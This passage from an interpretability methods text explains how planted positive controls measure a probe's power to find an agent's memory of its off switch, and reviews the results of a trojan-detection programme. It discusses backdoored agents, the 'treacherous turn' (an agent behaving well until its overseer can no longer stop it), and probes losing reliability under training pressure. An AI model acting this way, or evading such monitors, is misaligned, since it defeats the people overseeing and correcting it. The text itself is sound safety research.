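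The oil helps narrow down these explanations. If a probe on the Q-learning agent's memory reads "oil" with an AUROC of 0.95 at step 3 but "armed" no better than chance, the timing and the number of examples were adequate for at least one fact of the same kind. The network might still store the switch in another form. Leike and colleagues likewise point out that behavioural test suites can reveal a problem but can't prove that there isn't one.

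### Planting a concept to measure detection power

A positive control measures how often the method finds a representation that is present. One member of the team trains 20 further Q-learning agents in a version of the grid where an armed switch takes points away directly, as oil does, so that the switch affects what they learn. If these agents press the disabling button only when the switch is armed, they must remember the symbol. The same person trains another 20 agents without this change and shuffles all 40. A colleague who doesn't know which are which then searches each network by the same steps, using a success criterion the team set beforehand.

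Suppose the colleague finds all 20 planted cases. This doesn't show that the method always works. If its true detection rate is d, the chance of 20 successes in a row is d^20. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

d = 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.86

The one-sided 95 per cent lower bound on the detection rate is about 86 per cent. With one miss, the bound would fall to 78 per cent, and with only ten planted cases and no misses it would be 74 per cent. To get a bound of 95 per cent, the team would need 59 planted cases and no misses.

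The 20 agents without the planted concept are used to measure false alarms. If the colleague reports a record of the switch in none of them, the upper bound on the false-alarm rate is 14 per cent by the same calculation. If the colleague does report a record in one of them, the team should examine the case before counting it as a false alarm, because the network may have kept a trace of the symbol without being rewarded for it.

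Detection power also determines how much a negative result should change anyone's mind. Suppose someone thinks there is an even chance that an agent represents its off switch. If the method detects 86 per cent of agents that do and never gives a false alarm, a negative result lowers that chance to 0.07/0.57, or about 12 per cent. If the method detects only 50 per cent of them, a negative result lowers the chance to 33 per cent.

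The bound of 86 per cent applies only to cases like the planted ones. Those agents received a strong and steady reward for tracking the switch, whereas an unused record in an ordinary Q-learning agent might be much weaker. The team can plant weaker cases by making the switch matter in only one armed episode out of twenty, or by continuing to train for a while after the switch stops mattering. It should report a separate detection rate for each kind of case, because an average would depend on how many of each it planted.

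Training an agent against a probe can make the probe's readings unreliable, so the team should keep its probes out of training altogether.

### How well planted cases transfer

The trojan programme is the largest available test of how far we can trust such controls. Its teams had to tell networks with planted behaviours from clean ones, in several rounds with different kinds of network. The scores show how much success with planted cases varies, but they don't measure the power of probes, because this task is simpler than finding where a network stores a concept.

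In three rounds with reinforcement learning agents, Reese and colleagues report average AUROCs of 0.989, 0.947 and 0.950. The second figure is for Colorful Memory, where the agents had to remember the trigger. These averages are somewhat inflated because they include only detectors that had met a performance threshold.

Accuracy also varied widely between cases, which the averages don't show. For one of the colour patterns in Colorful Memory, only 5 of 17 judgements were correct. There were 17 detectors, so this probably reflects a single network that most of them misjudged. For three other patterns, only 9 or 10 of 17 judgements were correct. A team that planted its concept with one easy pattern would have greatly overestimated its power to detect the others.

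Well-trained agents were harder to classify. In Colorful Memory, detectors were right about 94.9 per cent of the time for agents with lower average reward on clean episodes and 85.4 per cent for those with higher reward. In the third round, which used a simulated wheeled robot, detectors were also less accurate on deeper networks (84.4 per cent) than on shallower ones (94.7 per cent). The planted agents in the off-switch experiment should therefore have the same architecture as the agents under test and perform the task as well as they do. Poorly trained planted agents would probably make the search look more sensitive than it is.

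Reese and colleagues found that methods developed for one kind of network often failed on others, and that adapting them took significant work. In a round with instruction-following language models, the detectors scored below 0.6, not much better than guessing. So a method that finds every planted switch in a gridworld agent would need new controls before anyone relied on its negative results for a language-model agent.

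It is also uncertain how closely planted behaviours resemble ones that arise unprompted. The programme's evaluators tried to produce a "treacherous turn", in which an agent behaves well until its observer can no longer stop it. They designed rewards that favoured this behaviour, but ordinary reinforcement learning did not produce it in the environments they tried. They could easily plant similar behaviour by altering the training data or having the agent imitate examples, but they had no spontaneous cases to compare with the planted ones. A team looking for off-switch representations would start with the same problem.
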